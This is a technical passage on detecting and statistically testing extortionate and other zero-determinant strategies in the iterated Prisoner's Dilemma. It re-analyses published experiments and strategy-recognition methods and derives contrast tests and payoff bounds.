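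All of these methods assume a linear relationship and estimate its slope. If a strategy enforces no such relationship, the payoffs scatter widely, but Deming regression would treat that scatter as noise and still return a slope.

### Testing a stated line

An investigator who already has a particular line in mind can test it without fitting one. For each co-player, the investigator calculates the average discrepancy from that line, then tests whether these values scatter around zero by more than sampling noise would explain. Errors in either player's average payoff add to the scatter but cannot bias a slope, because none is estimated.

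The variance to expect has two parts. One comes from the luck in X's own choices, as calculated earlier for a finite match. The other comes from payoff noise and, for an extortion factor of 3, is

(variance of X's error + 9 × variance of Y's error − 6 × their covariance) / T,

with the variances and the covariance measured per round. In the 60-round example, independent noise contributes 0.15 + 1.35 = 1.50, and luck contributes up to about 0.64 against a full cooperator. The average discrepancy of one match therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.5, most of it due to noise in Y's payoff, which the factor of 3 magnifies.

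The test divides each squared discrepancy by its expected variance and adds up the results. If X enforces the line, each term averages about 1, so the sum should be close to the number of co-players. The investigator rejects the line if the sum exceeds a limit from the chi-squared distribution, which is 31.4 for 20 co-players at the 5% level. If the investigator first fits the line to the same points, the limit must be lower because the fit has already reduced the scatter.

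A small sum is weak evidence if the expected variance is large, because almost any line would then pass.

### When the two errors are related

Most of these corrections assume that the error in X's average is unrelated to the error in Y's, which is often untrue. A shock that raises or lowers both agents' payoffs produces errors in the same direction, while a payment credited to the wrong agent produces errors in opposite directions. If someone records X's cooperation as defection in a CC round, X's payoff appears 2 points too high and Y's 3 points too low.

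Errors in the same direction can make an equaliser look extortionate. Suppose X holds Y's true average constant, X's own true averages again have a standard deviation of 0.6, and both recorded averages contain the same error, with variance 0.15. The expected slope is 0.15/0.51, or 0.29, which corresponds to an extortion factor of 3.4. If the errors are equal and opposite, strong extortion has an expected slope of (0.12 − 0.15)/0.51, or about −0.06, and looks like an equaliser.

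X's luck has a similar effect when the payoffs are recorded perfectly. If X happens to cooperate more often than its probabilities imply, it usually lowers its own average payoff and raises Y's. When X plays strong extortion for 60 rounds against a full cooperator, luck moves X's average by about 0.15 and Y's by about 0.22 in the opposite direction. But if Y responds to the extra cooperation by cooperating too, both averages rise and the point moves along the line.

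The test of a stated line can allow for correlated errors through the covariance term, but the investigator has to know the covariance. The usual form of Deming regression has no such term.

### Sixty students in Kiel and Hamburg

Experiments with a known enforcer show how these methods perform on real matches. Hilbe and colleagues had each of 60 students play 60 rounds against one of four programs. The students did not know whether they faced a person or a computer, or how long the game would last. The programs were strong extortion, the generous strategy with a factor of 3, and mild versions of both with a factor of 1.5. Mild extortion cooperates with probabilities (6/7, 0, 11/14, 0) and mild generosity with (1, 1/13, 1, 2/13). For each line, the experimenters chose the largest workable φ to make the payoffs vary less.

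The averages below are on the payoff scale used here, not in euros. The experimenters' supplement lists both payoffs for all 60 matches. The fitted slopes and their 95% intervals were calculated from that list for this report.

| Program | Matches | Program's average | Students' average | Designed slope | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.33 | 0.37 (0.23 to 0.51) |
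| Mild extortion | 14 | 2.08 | 1.65 | 0.67 | 0.60 (0.35 to 0.85) |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 2.35 | 2.60 | 0.67 | 0.55 (0.47 to 0.63) |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 2.37 | 2.80 | 0.33 | 0.24 (0.15 to 0.34) |

The extortionate programs finished ahead in 29 of their 30 matches and tied in the other. The generous programs never finished ahead. Hilbe and colleagues tested these differences with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired values, and found all four significant. These results support the direction of the advantage, but they do not show that the programs enforced a linear relation between the payoffs. A program that always defected would also never finish behind its co-player, even though it enforces no extortionate relation.

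The article describes the payoffs as fitting "reasonably to the linear prediction" and shows a plot, but neither it nor its supplement contains a formal test of fit. The plot shows the narrow band in which the *expected* payoffs must fall, and 10 of the 16 points for strong extortion lie outside it. This is not evidence against enforcement, because chance moves the actual payoffs by much more than the band's width.

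The supplement also gives the number of times each side cooperated. Together with the payoffs, these counts determine how often each of the four outcomes occurred, which is enough to test a stated line. The first student listed under strong extortion had 12 rounds of CC, 9 of CD, 19 of DC and 20 of DD, with the program's move written first. The total discrepancy is −32. The randomness in X's moves contributes a variance of 36 for each CC round and 42 for each DC round, for a total of 1,230. The match therefore adds 32²/1,230, or 0.83, to the sum.

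| Program | Matches that can vary | Sum of squared discrepancies, each divided by its variance | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 15.1 | 26.3 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 26.2 | 23.7 |
| Mild generosity | 11 | 10.1 | 19.7 |
| Strong generosity | 14 | 15.5 | 23.7 |

Five matches against generous programs are excluded because both sides cooperated in every round, so the payoffs had no random variation. Each of these matches puts a point at (3, 3) and gives no information about the slope.

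Three programs fit their lines about as closely as chance predicts. Mild extortion narrowly fails the test, and nearly half of its sum comes from the student described at the start of this section, whose averages matched those of a student facing strong extortion. The program cooperated with that student 11 times, while its probabilities implied 17 or 18. The sums do not adjust for the ends of a match. If that student cooperated in the last round, the adjustment would bring mild extortion's sum just inside the limit.

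The test can also reject a wrong line. If the program in the 16 strong extortion matches had instead played mild extortion, their total discrepancies, calculated with a factor of 1.5, should have added up to nearly zero, with a standard deviation of about 46 points. They add up to 483 points, and the ends of the matches could account for at most 96 of those.

Mild generosity passes the test, although the interval around its fitted slope excludes the designed value. The interval is too narrow because ordinary regression assumes equal scatter in every match. Scatter is almost zero in matches close to full cooperation and greatest in those furthest from it, which largely determine the slope. Allowing for this difference widens the interval to about 0.44 to 0.66. The program's opening cooperation could account for about another 0.04, because a student who keeps defecting retains the advantage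 it gives.

Each point's position along its line depends on the student. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reports that students began with similar cooperation rates against the two strong programs, averaging 31.3% over the first three rounds. By the last three rounds, the rate had reached 85.4% against strong generosity but only 33.3% against strong extortion. As a result, the points for strong generosity cluster near (3, 3). That program averaged more than 2.8 in nine of the 16 matches, and the slope of its line depends largely on five students who held its average below 1.6.

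Hilbe and colleagues also regressed both payoffs on the students' cooperation rates, to find out how much students lost by withholding cooperation to punish the program. With strong extortion, cooperating in 10% fewer rounds lowered the program's payoff by 0.29 points per round and the student's by 0.11, a ratio of about 2.6. They noted that this is close to typical values in experiments on costly punishment. But a program that enforces a factor of 3 makes the ratio close to 3 whatever students intend, so the similarity results from the factor the experimenters chose. Dividing the students' figures by the programs' gives slopes of 0.38, 0.68, 0.55 and 0.27, in the order of the table. Three of the four are about as close to the designed values as the slopes from the direct regression, or closer.

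### Two hundred and fifty-six students in Hangzhou

Wang and colleagues used only strong extortion and strong generosity, but varied the length of the match and what the students knew. They divided 256 students at Zhejiang University equally among eight treatments. A match lasted at least 60 or 500 rounds, depending on the treatment, after which each round had a 10% chance of being the last. Half the students knew they were playing against a fixed computer program, and the others knew only that they had a fixed opponent.

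The extortionate program earned more than the generous one only when students knew they faced a computer and played 500 rounds. When informed students played 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. The generous program earned more whenever students did not know they faced a computer. The experimenters suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine and that 60 rounds may be too few to learn how a random strategy behaves.

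An earlier account of the two 500-round treatments with informed students, by Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, gives these averages and standard deviations:

| Program | Program's average | Students' average |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 2.943 (0.511) | 1.703 (0.200) |
| Strong generosity | 2.263 (0.788) | 2.746 (0.260) |

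A regression slope cannot exceed the standard deviation of Y's averages divided by that of X's, so the fitted slopes can be at most 0.39 for extortion and 0.33 for generosity. Both programs had a designed slope of 1/3. The fitted slope for generosity could therefore match the designed slope only if the points lay almost perfectly on a line.

Wang and colleagues plotted all eight treatments against the predicted lines and concluded that the programs enforce a linear relation. The statistical tests listed in their article compare treatments, check for trends over time, or count how many extortioners averaged more than 3. None tests how well the points fit the predicted lines.

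The published averages allow a partial check of enforcement. For strong generosity, the average of (π_X − 3) − 3(π_Y − 3) is 0.025, with an expected standard error of about 0.023, so the result is consistent with enforcement. For strong extortion, the average discrepancy is 1.943 − 3 × 0.703, or −0.166. This is about four times the expected standard error of 0.041, and rounding in the published figures is too small to explain it.

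The difference in behaviour is slight. The program cooperated in 43.6% of rounds, and its stated probabilities imply 42.3%. Its gain was about 2.8 times the students' instead of 3 times. The published averages are not enough to identify the cause. The standard error depends on the assumption that luck was independent from match to match, which would be wrong if, for example, the software reused the same sequence of random numbers.

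The mean point lies only about 0.06 above the predicted line, a gap too small to see on a plot of the whole payoff plane. But with 16,000 rounds of data, a test of the exact line can still reject it, even though the investigators programmed X to enforce it. Reports should therefore give the size of a departure as well as its statistical significance.

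## Round-by-round records and the reconstruction of a strategy

Payoff totals depend on both agents, so they are only indirect evidence of X's strategy. An investigator with a log of every round can also see what X did after each outcome, and can use this to estimate the four probabilities that make up a memory-one strategy. If X responds only to the last round, these probabilities determine how it would play against any co-player, including ones it has never met.

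The estimates come from counting. For example, the estimate of X's probability of cooperating after CC is the share of CC rounds after which X cooperated in the next round, excluding rounds that ended a match.

### Fitting the nearest extortionate strategy

Knight, Harper, Glynatsi and Gillard turned these estimates into a measure of extortion in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which appeared in 2024. Their method uses the change in X's cooperation after each outcome, meaning the probability that X cooperates next minus X's current move. An extortionate strategy makes this change equal to α(s_X − 1) + β(s_Y − 1), and its extortion factor χ is −β/α. With the present payoffs, the four changes are:

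- after CC, 2α + 2β
- after CD, −α + 4β
- after DC, 4α − β
- after DD, 0

With only two unknowns, α and β, the method can rarely match all four estimates exactly, so it picks the values that minimise the sum of the squared gaps. That minimum is the squared error, or SSE, which is zero if the estimates fit an extortionate strategy perfectly.

The fit is simple enough to do by hand. Let c_CC, c_CD and c_DC be the estimated changes after those three outcomes, and calculate

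A = 2c_CC − c_CD + 4c_DC and B = 2c_CC + 4c_CD − c_DC.

Then α = (21A + 4B)/425 and β = (4A + 21B)/425.

The method treats X as a suspected extortioner if the SSE is small and χ is above 1. Knight and colleagues let the investigator decide how small the SSE must be.

*A (very reproducible) paper about recognising zero determinant strategies*, a post on Knight's blog Un peu de math, explains how to download the code and data and run the method on other logs. The formula in the post reverses the signs of the changes after CC and CD, so using it as written gives tit-for-tat a χ of −1 instead of the correct 1.

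### A 20-round example

Their worked example is a match between Extort-2, an extortionate strategy with a factor of 2, and a co-player that alternates between cooperation and defection. Extort-2 cooperates with probabilities (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0). The 20 rounds contain 19 responses to count:

| Outcome | Responses | X cooperated | Estimate | True probability | Nearest extortionate strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
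| CC | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| CD | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| DC | 8 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.33 | 0.475 |
| DD | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated changes are 0, −0.8, 0.375 and 0. These give A = 2.3 and B = −3.575, so α = 0.08 and β = −0.155. The extortion factor χ is therefore 0.155/0.08, or about 1.94. The last column differs from the estimates by 0.15, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the SSE is 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.0425. With the true probabilities, χ would be 2 and the SSE would be 0.

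Luck partly explains why χ came out so close. If X had cooperated after two of the five CD rounds instead of one, with the other counts unchanged, χ would have been 1.51.

### Reading χ and SSE together

Neither number is enough by itself. The table shows the fit for strategies whose probabilities are known exactly, so none of the SSE comes from sampling error.

| Strategy | Probabilities | χ | SSE |
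|---|---|---|---|
| Extort-2 | (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Always defects | (0, 0, 0, 0) | −2.89 | 0.059 |
| ZD-SET-2 | (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | 2.4 | 0.066 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 16 | 1.24 |
| Always cooperates | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.06 | 1.24 |

Always defecting has an SSE of only 0.059, close to what the real extortioner produced in 20 rounds, but its χ is negative. The nearest point found by the fit would require X to cooperate with a probability of −0.12 after CD and after DC, which is impossible. Win-stay, lose-shift has a χ of 16, which would suggest severe extortion, but its SSE is too large for that χ to be meaningful.

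ZD-SET-2 is harder to classify because it has a χ above 1 and a small SSE. It is an equaliser that holds Y's average payoff at 2, and if Y always defects, X averages only 0.75. An investigator who set the SSE threshold at 0.1 would call this extortion. A threshold of 0.05 would exclude it, but sampling error in a short log could easily push a real extortioner's SSE above 0.05.

### The validation and the tournament

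To validate the method, Knight and colleagues re-ran Stewart and Plotkin's 19-strategy tournament, repeating each 2,000-round match 60 times. The mean SSE was about zero for Extort-2 and far from zero for the strategy that always cooperates. They then ran a larger tournament with 204 strategies from the Axelrod library. For extortionate strategies with factors of 2, 3, 4 and 10, the method recovered factors of 1.998, 3.002, 4.000 and 10.007, with SSEs that rounded to zero.

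Counting therefore recovers a memory-one strategy well when there is plenty of data. The published comparison is less informative about strategies that are not extortionate. Win-stay, lose-shift enforces no linear relation, yet the comparison lists it among the ZD strategies, with a "theoretic" χ of 16 and a measured χ of 16. The theoretical figure comes from applying the same fit to the exact probabilities, so the agreement only confirms the arithmetic. Knight and colleagues attribute the SSEs above 1 to strategies that fail to play extortionately in every match, but for win-stay, lose-shift the fit would leave an SSE of 1.24 even with perfect data.

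In the large tournament, the extortioners won most of their matches and finished near the bottom on points:

| Strategy | Rank by score | Matches won | Mean SSE | Median χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 1 | 23% | 1.057 | 0.06 |
| Tit-for-tat | 69 | 0% | 0.773 | 0.06 |
| Extort-2 | 200 | 85% | 0.019 | 2.01 |
| Always defects | 203 | 93% | 0.059 | −2.89 |

The winner, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, is a lookup table that an evolutionary algorithm trained to score highly. The top scorers had high SSEs against one another and lower SSEs against many of the low scorers. Knight and colleagues conclude that successful strategies adapt, cooperating with strong opponents and extorting weak ones. They add that matches against the weakest opponents often settled into mutual defection. A low SSE in those matches does not necessarily mean extortion, as the figures for always defecting show.

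### Outcomes that never occur

The high SSEs at the top of the table can also be explained by how gaps in the log are filled. If both agents cooperate throughout a match, CC is the only outcome, and the log contains no information about how likely X is to cooperate after the other three outcomes. Knight and colleagues fill each gap with X's overall rate of cooperation. Here that rate is 1, so they record X as (1, 1, 1, 1), a strategy that would go on cooperating with a defector. This produces an SSE of 1.24 and a χ of 0.06, the median χ of all the top scorers they list.

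Tit-for-tat is deterministic, so every estimate from an observed outcome is exact. Its mean SSE of 0.773 therefore comes entirely from the values filled in for outcomes that did not occur in a match.

The same substitution can hide real extortion. Suppose X plays strong extortion and Y always cooperates. Only CC and DC can occur, and X's overall cooperation rate is 7/11. The filled-in strategy is (9/13, 7/11, 7/13, 7/11), for which χ is 1.6 and the SSE is 0.5, even if the match is so long that the two observed probabilities are exact. The true values are 3 and 0. (The article names the third and fourth probabilities as the missing ones in such a match, but in its own ordering they are the second and fourth.)

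This also weakens the article's evidence that adaptability matters. Knight and colleagues base that conclusion on a simulated evolving population, in which three summary statistics of a strategy's SSE accounted for 65% of the variation in how common the strategy became. But the correlation could reflect cooperation as much as adaptability, because a strategy that often settles into mutual cooperation will have many SSEs near 1.24, whether or not it could adapt to a weaker opponent, and will also score well.

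### A single test for every ZD strategy

The fit to extortionate strategies assumes that the enforced line passes through (1, 1). An investigator who does not know which line X might be enforcing can first test whether X's strategy is ZD at all. The test below is an original derivation, not a published procedure.

Under any ZD strategy, the four changes in X's cooperation equal αs_X + βs_Y + γ for some constants α, β and γ. In the order CC, CD, DC, DD, X's payoffs are (3, 0, 5, 1) and Y's are (3, 5, 0, 1). Now give the four outcomes the weights 3, −2, −2 and 1:

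- X's payoffs add up to 9 − 0 − 10 + 1 = 0.
- Y's payoffs add up to 9 − 10 − 0 + 1 = 0.
- A constant adds up to zero, because the weights themselves do.

The weighted sum of the changes must therefore be zero as well. Written out in terms of X's probabilities, the condition is

3p_CC + p_DD − 2(p_CD + p_DC) − 1 = 0.

The left side is the contrast. The converse also holds, because any four numbers that satisfy this equation can be written in the form αs_X + βs_Y + γ. *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (Chen, Wang and Fu, 2022) gives an equation for the plane that contains all ZD strategies under general payoffs, and it reduces to the same condition for the payoffs used here.

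| Strategy | 3p_CC + p_DD | 2(p_CD + p_DC) | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Equaliser, (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) | 7/3 | 4/3 | 0 |
| Strong extortion, (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0) | 27/13 | 14/13 | 0 |
| Unconditional, (q, q, q, q) | 4q | 4q | −1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The contrast also explains why always defecting has a low SSE. The squared distance from a strategy to the ZD plane is the contrast squared, divided by 18 (the sum of the squared weights). Every unconditional strategy has a contrast of −1, so its squared distance is only 1/18, or 0.056. An agent that ignores Y completely can therefore have a squared distance that looks tiny.

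A contrast of −1 rules out a ZD strategy but not an enforced line, since unconditional strategies also enforce downward-sloping lines. If the contrast is near −1, the investigator should check whether the four estimates are equal.

The weights depend on the payoffs. Many studies use the donation game, in which an agent that cooperates gives up *c* to give the other agent a larger benefit *b*. The condition then becomes p_CC + p_DD − p_CD − p_DC = 0. Every unconditional strategy satisfies this condition, so the contrast cannot distinguish an agent that responds to Y from one that does not. Chen and colleagues show that unconditional strategies count as ZD whenever the payoffs for CD and DC have the same sum as those for CC and DD, as they do in the donation game.

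### The standard error

Each estimate is a proportion, so its variance is p(1 − p)/n, where *n* is the number of responses counted. If X draws each move afresh, the errors in the four estimates are approximately independent in a long log, and the variance of the contrast is

9p_CC(1 − p_CC)/n_CC + 4p_CD(1 − p_CD)/n_CD + 4p_DC(1 − p_DC)/n_DC + p_DD(1 − p_DD)/n_DD.

The standard error is the square root of this variance. At the 5% level, the investigator rejects the hypothesis that X plays a ZD strategy if the contrast is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

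In the 20-round example, the contrast is 3 + 0 − 2(0.2 + 0.375) − 1 = 0.85. The estimates give a variance of 0 + 0.128 + 0.117 + 0 = 0.245 and a standard error of 0.5. This standard error is too small because X cooperated after both CC rounds, so the formula gives that estimate zero variance, as if X were certain to cooperate. With the true probabilities, the standard error is 0.87. An investigator who does not know them can add one imaginary cooperation and one imaginary defection to each count before calculating the variance, which raises the standard error to 0.81.

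The log passes with any of these standard errors, but the result is weak. With a standard error of 0.87, an unconditional agent would usually pass too, and an investigator would need a much longer log to tell the two kinds of agent apart.

Persistence can also produce a small contrast. Suppose X repeats its last move with probability 0.9 and otherwise tosses a coin. Its probabilities are (0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05) and its contrast is −0.1. This agent never responds to Y, and it enforces no line because it is neither ZD nor unconditional. Its contrast is small only because its probabilities are close to (1, 1, 0, 0), the strategy that repeats its first move forever. That strategy has a contrast of zero, with α, β and γ all zero, and enforces nothing. An investigator should therefore compare the contrast with the size of the changes in X's cooperation, and distrust a small contrast if the changes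 are also small.

### From the contrast to the line

If X passes, the next step is to find the line. Chen and colleagues give formulas for the baseline *l*, where the line crosses the diagonal of equal payoffs, and for the factor χ. For the present payoffs they are

*l* = (5p_CC − 3p_CD − 3p_DC − 2) / (2p_CC − p_CD − p_DC − 1)

χ = (5p_CC − 2p_CD − 3p_DC − 3) / (2 − 5p_CC + 3p_CD + 2p_DC).

The formulas give strong extortion a baseline of 1 and a factor of 3. They give the generous strategy (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11) a baseline of 3 and the same factor. The extortion fit assumes the wrong baseline for the generous strategies in the tournament, so it gives them a χ of about 0.89.

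The formulas work poorly on short logs. In the 20-round example, they give a baseline of 3 and a factor of −0.29, when the true values are 1 and 2. The extortion fit avoids this instability by fixing the baseline in advance. It is the better choice for an investigator who specifically suspects extortion, but it will misdescribe any other kind of enforcer.

### Missing outcomes in the contrast

When an outcome never occurs, the investigator can let the unknown probability range from 0 to 1 instead of filling in a value. Against a full cooperator, p_CD and p_DD are missing, and together they can contribute anything from −2 to 1 to the contrast. For strong extortion, the observed part of the contrast is zero, so the whole contrast lies between −2 and 1. For the program that cooperates at random with probability 7/11, it lies between −2.36 and 0.64.

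Both ranges include zero, and would still include it however long this pairing continued. The ZD strategy (7/11, 0, 7/11, 4/11) would play against a full cooperator exactly as the random program does. If both agents always cooperate, the range is even wider, from −2 to 3.

The investigator can combine counts from several co-players if X uses the same strategy against all of them. The investigator can also choose co-players that make the missing outcomes occur. Knight and colleagues also suggest measuring strategies in a noisy setting, where occasional mistakes would lead to outcomes that the agents normally avoid.

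### Agents with longer memories

Knight and colleagues point out that the four probabilities can be estimated for an agent with any length of memory. But if the agent looks back further than one round, the probabilities describe only its average behaviour in that match and may change with the co-player.

*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* describes a strategy that the contrast would miss, a delayed version of tit-for-tat that cooperates exactly when Y cooperated two rounds earlier. Like ordinary tit-for-tat, it enforces equal payoffs. Suppose X uses this strategy and Y chooses each move by tossing a coin. Y's move two rounds earlier is then unrelated to the outcome of the last round, so in a long log the estimated probability that X cooperates is about 1/2 after each of the four outcomes. The contrast is about −1, which makes X look like an agent that ignores Y.

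The relation would still be detectable from the payoffs. X's cooperations are Y's shifted by two rounds, so the two totals cannot differ by more than 10 points, however long the match. An investigator with a full log should therefore test the average discrepancy as well as the contrast.

One can also test for longer memory directly by splitting each count according to the outcome of the round before. With delayed tit-for-tat, the split would show X always cooperating after one of Y's earlier moves and never after the other. But two rounds have 16 possible joint outcomes, so each count becomes much smaller.

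Some agents with longer memories enforce relations that involve more than average payoffs. Ueda (2020), in *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, constructs a variant of tit-for-tat that cooperates after CC and defects after DD. After CD, it defects if the round before was also CD, cooperates if that round was DC, and otherwise cooperates with probability 1/2. The one-round estimate of p_CD would mix these three responses in proportions that depend on how Y plays.

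Let *d* be X's payoff minus Y's in a single round. In the long run, Ueda's strategy makes the average product of *d* in consecutive rounds equal to 5 times the average of *d*. The average payoffs alone need not satisfy any fixed linear relation, so a payoff test would not detect this either. An investigator who suspected this relation could check for it in the log by multiplying the payoff differences in consecutive rounds.

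### Agents that change during the match

Y can change its behaviour without invalidating the estimates, as long as X keeps to one memory-one strategy. Such changes may help by producing outcomes that would otherwise be rare. If X changes its strategy, however, the estimates average over different strategies.

Such averages can create a false positive. Suppose X plays win-stay, lose-shift for the first quarter of a long match and tosses a coin each round after that, while Y tosses a coin throughout. All four outcomes are equally common in each part, so the estimates approach (5/8, 3/8, 3/8, 5/8), which gives a contrast of exactly zero. But the contrast was 3 in the first part and −1 in the second, so X never played a ZD strategy.

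Averaging can also hide enforcement. If X switches from one ZD strategy to another, and the relative frequencies of the outcomes differ before and after the switch, the four estimates mix the two strategies in different proportions. The estimated strategy can then lie well off the ZD plane even though X was enforcing a relation throughout.

Splitting the log in half and comparing the estimates would reveal a large change near the middle. An investigator who does not know when the change happened could repeat the comparison after every round, but each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) addresses this problem for players who observe one another's actions but not the probabilities behind them. In one version of its method, players test continuously for departures from an agreed strategy, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen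 limit however long they play. A second version handles a wider range of departures but lacks that guarantee.

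## Tests for bounds instead of exact lines

X can also limit the payoffs without holding them to a line. Suppose X mixes tit-for-tat and constant defection in equal parts. It then cooperates with probability 1/2 after Y cooperates and defects after Y defects, so its four probabilities are (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0). The contrast is −0.5, which rules out a ZD strategy, and X is not unconditional either. If Y always defects, both agents average 1. Three other co-players would produce these long-run averages:

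| What Y does | π_X | π_Y | X's gain divided by Y's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Cooperates at random, half the time | 2.63 | 1.38 | 4.3 |
| Alternates between cooperation and defection | 2.75 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Dimou and McAvoy simulated mixtures of this kind against 10,000 randomly chosen co-players and found that, in this game, the payoffs generally fill a two-dimensional region. For the equal mixture, the region is a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (2.75, 1.5) and (4, 1.5). Whatever Y does, X's gain above 1 is between 3.5 and 6 times Y's. X is extorting Y in practice, but with enough data a test for one exact factor would reject the hypothesis of extortion.

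### Corrections that are large enough

A ZD strategy makes corrections in exact proportion to the discrepancy. A bound requires less. X keeps the long-run average discrepancy at or above zero if, for some positive number W, the discrepancy after every outcome is at least W times the expected change in X's cooperation. The changes still cancel over a long match, so only the surplus is left. For the equal mixture and a factor of 3.5, W is 15:

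| Outcome | (s_X − 1) − 3.5(s_Y − 1) | 15 × expected change | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | −5 | −7.5 | 2.5 |
| CD | −15 | −15 | 0 |
| DC | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average discrepancy is therefore 2.5 times the share of CC rounds, which cannot be negative.

Hao, Li and Zhou (2018), in *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave conditions of this type for ceilings and floors on Y's payoff and for sloping boundaries. To hold Y to an average of at most 2 in the present game, it is enough that

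- p_CC ≤ 1 − (1 − p_CD)/3
- p_DC ≤ 2(1 − p_CD)/3
- p_DD ≤ (1 − p_CD)/3.

If p_CD is 0 and all three inequalities hold as equalities, X plays the equaliser (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3). Lowering any of the other three probabilities keeps the ceiling on Y's payoff but lets the payoff fall below it. Reversing the inequalities gives a floor.

### Tit-for-tat's limit on the gap

When X plays tit-for-tat, the two totals never differ by more than 5 points. The agents' payoffs differ only in CD rounds, when Y gets 5 more, and in DC rounds, when X does. After Y defects against a cooperating X, X defects until Y cooperates again, and X's 5 extra points in that round close the gap. If X opens with cooperation, Y is therefore 5 points ahead after every round in which it defected and level after every round in which it cooperated.

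A single larger gap therefore refutes tit-for-tat without a significance level, but only if X never makes a mistake. If X defects once by mistake, the gap shifts by 5 points for the rest of the match.

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, proved that in every symmetric two-action game Y cannot beat tit-for-tat by more than the largest payoff difference in one round. Their proof covers a wider class of rules, in which X copies Y's last action whenever Y earned more in that round, and otherwise either copies it or repeats its own. The class includes always defecting and grim trigger, which cooperates until Y defects and then defects forever. Against either of these two rules, Y cannot get more than 5 points ahead, but X can lead by any amount. If X finishes 50 points ahead, then X was not playing tit-for-tat but could have been playing either of the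 other two.

The limit can fail when there are more than two actions. In a three-action example from the same article, Y cycles through the actions and gains 8 points on tit-for-tat every three rounds. The limit holds only if one can assign each action a number so that the payoff difference in any round equals the number for one agent's action minus the number for the other's.

Where the limit holds, it holds even if Y decides when to end the match. The same is not generally true of exact lines. *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control* (Kangas, 2026) assumes that Y can leave after seeing the result of any round. X can then enforce a linear relation between expected totals only if the expected discrepancy is zero in every round, because Y might leave before X can correct a discrepancy in a later round. In the present game, X must therefore cooperate with the same probability in every round,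 and the relation always involves the expected length of the match.

Bounds on the expected total are more robust. Under strong extortion, the expected total discrepancy stays within 13 points of zero even if Y chooses when to leave, as long as the expected length is finite, because Y cannot predict X's next random draw. The investigator should use totals here because Y can distort the per-round averages by quitting while ahead.

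### Rivals and partners

Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, defined two classes of strategy by what they guarantee against every co-player. A player X using a competitive, or rival, strategy never averages less than the co-player Y. If X uses a partner strategy, X is never the first to defect, and whenever X averages less than 3, so does Y. Y can still cause an unfair outcome against a partner, but would have earned more by cooperating throughout.

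The table below gives their conditions for memory-one strategies in long matches, using the present payoffs. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the smallest W that works.

| Class | Average that cannot be negative | Conditions | Smallest W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | s_X − s_Y | Opens with D, p_DD = 0, p_CD + p_DC ≤ 1 | 5/(1 − p_CD) |
| Partner | 3 − s_Y | Opens with C, p_CC = 1, p_CD + p_DD < 1, p_DC < 1.5(1 − p_CD) | 2/(1 − p_CD) |

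Strong extortion and always defecting are both rival strategies. The generous strategy (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11) is a partner strategy. Win-stay, lose-shift is neither, because when X plays it against a Y that always defects, X averages 0.5 while Y averages 3, the same as Y would get from mutual cooperation.

The two classes overlap. In the limit of a long match, tit-for-tat belongs to both. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a supercomputer search of deterministic strategies that remember three rounds, a tiny fraction of which are both partners and rivals. Evidence that X is a rival is therefore not evidence against X being a partner.

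Hilbe and colleagues show that when matches end at random, partner strategies exist only if the chance of another round is above 1/2. For tit-for-tat to be a partner strategy, the chance must be above 2/3, which means matches last more than three rounds on average.

Some rivals cannot fall behind even through bad luck. Strong extortion opens with defection and never cooperates after CD or DD, so a DC round must come before each CD round, and the program's running total can never be below Y's. The program therefore could not have lost to any of the 16 students it played in Kiel and Hamburg. A rival that sometimes cooperates again after CD can have several CD rounds in a row and finish behind by chance.

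### Regions that hide an exact constraint

X may be enforcing a constraint exactly even when the payoff pairs fill a region. Dimou and McAvoy begin with the generous relation 3 − π_X = 2(3 − π_Y). With X's payoff on the vertical axis, this is a line of slope 2 through the mutual cooperation point. The discrepancy (3 − s_X) − 2(3 − s_Y) is 0, 7, −8 and −2 after CC, CD, DC and DD. They multiply the negative values by a constant, ℓ, and have X hold the average of the resulting quantity at zero. They call this constraint non-affine because no weighted sum of the two payoffs plus a constant can express it.

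They plotted the resulting payoffs for three values of ℓ with a discount factor of 0.95, or 20 rounds on average. At 1.2, X's shortfall from 3 is at least twice Y's. At 0.8, it is at most twice Y's. The constraint confines the expected payoffs to a triangle, whose corners can be calculated from the four values:

| ℓ | Corners, as (π_X, π_Y) |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | (3, 3), (0.81, 1.74), (2.61, 2.39) |
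| 1 | (3, 3), (0.78, 1.89), (2.33, 2.67), all on one line |
| 1.2 | (3, 3), (0.74, 2.02), (2.11, 2.89) |

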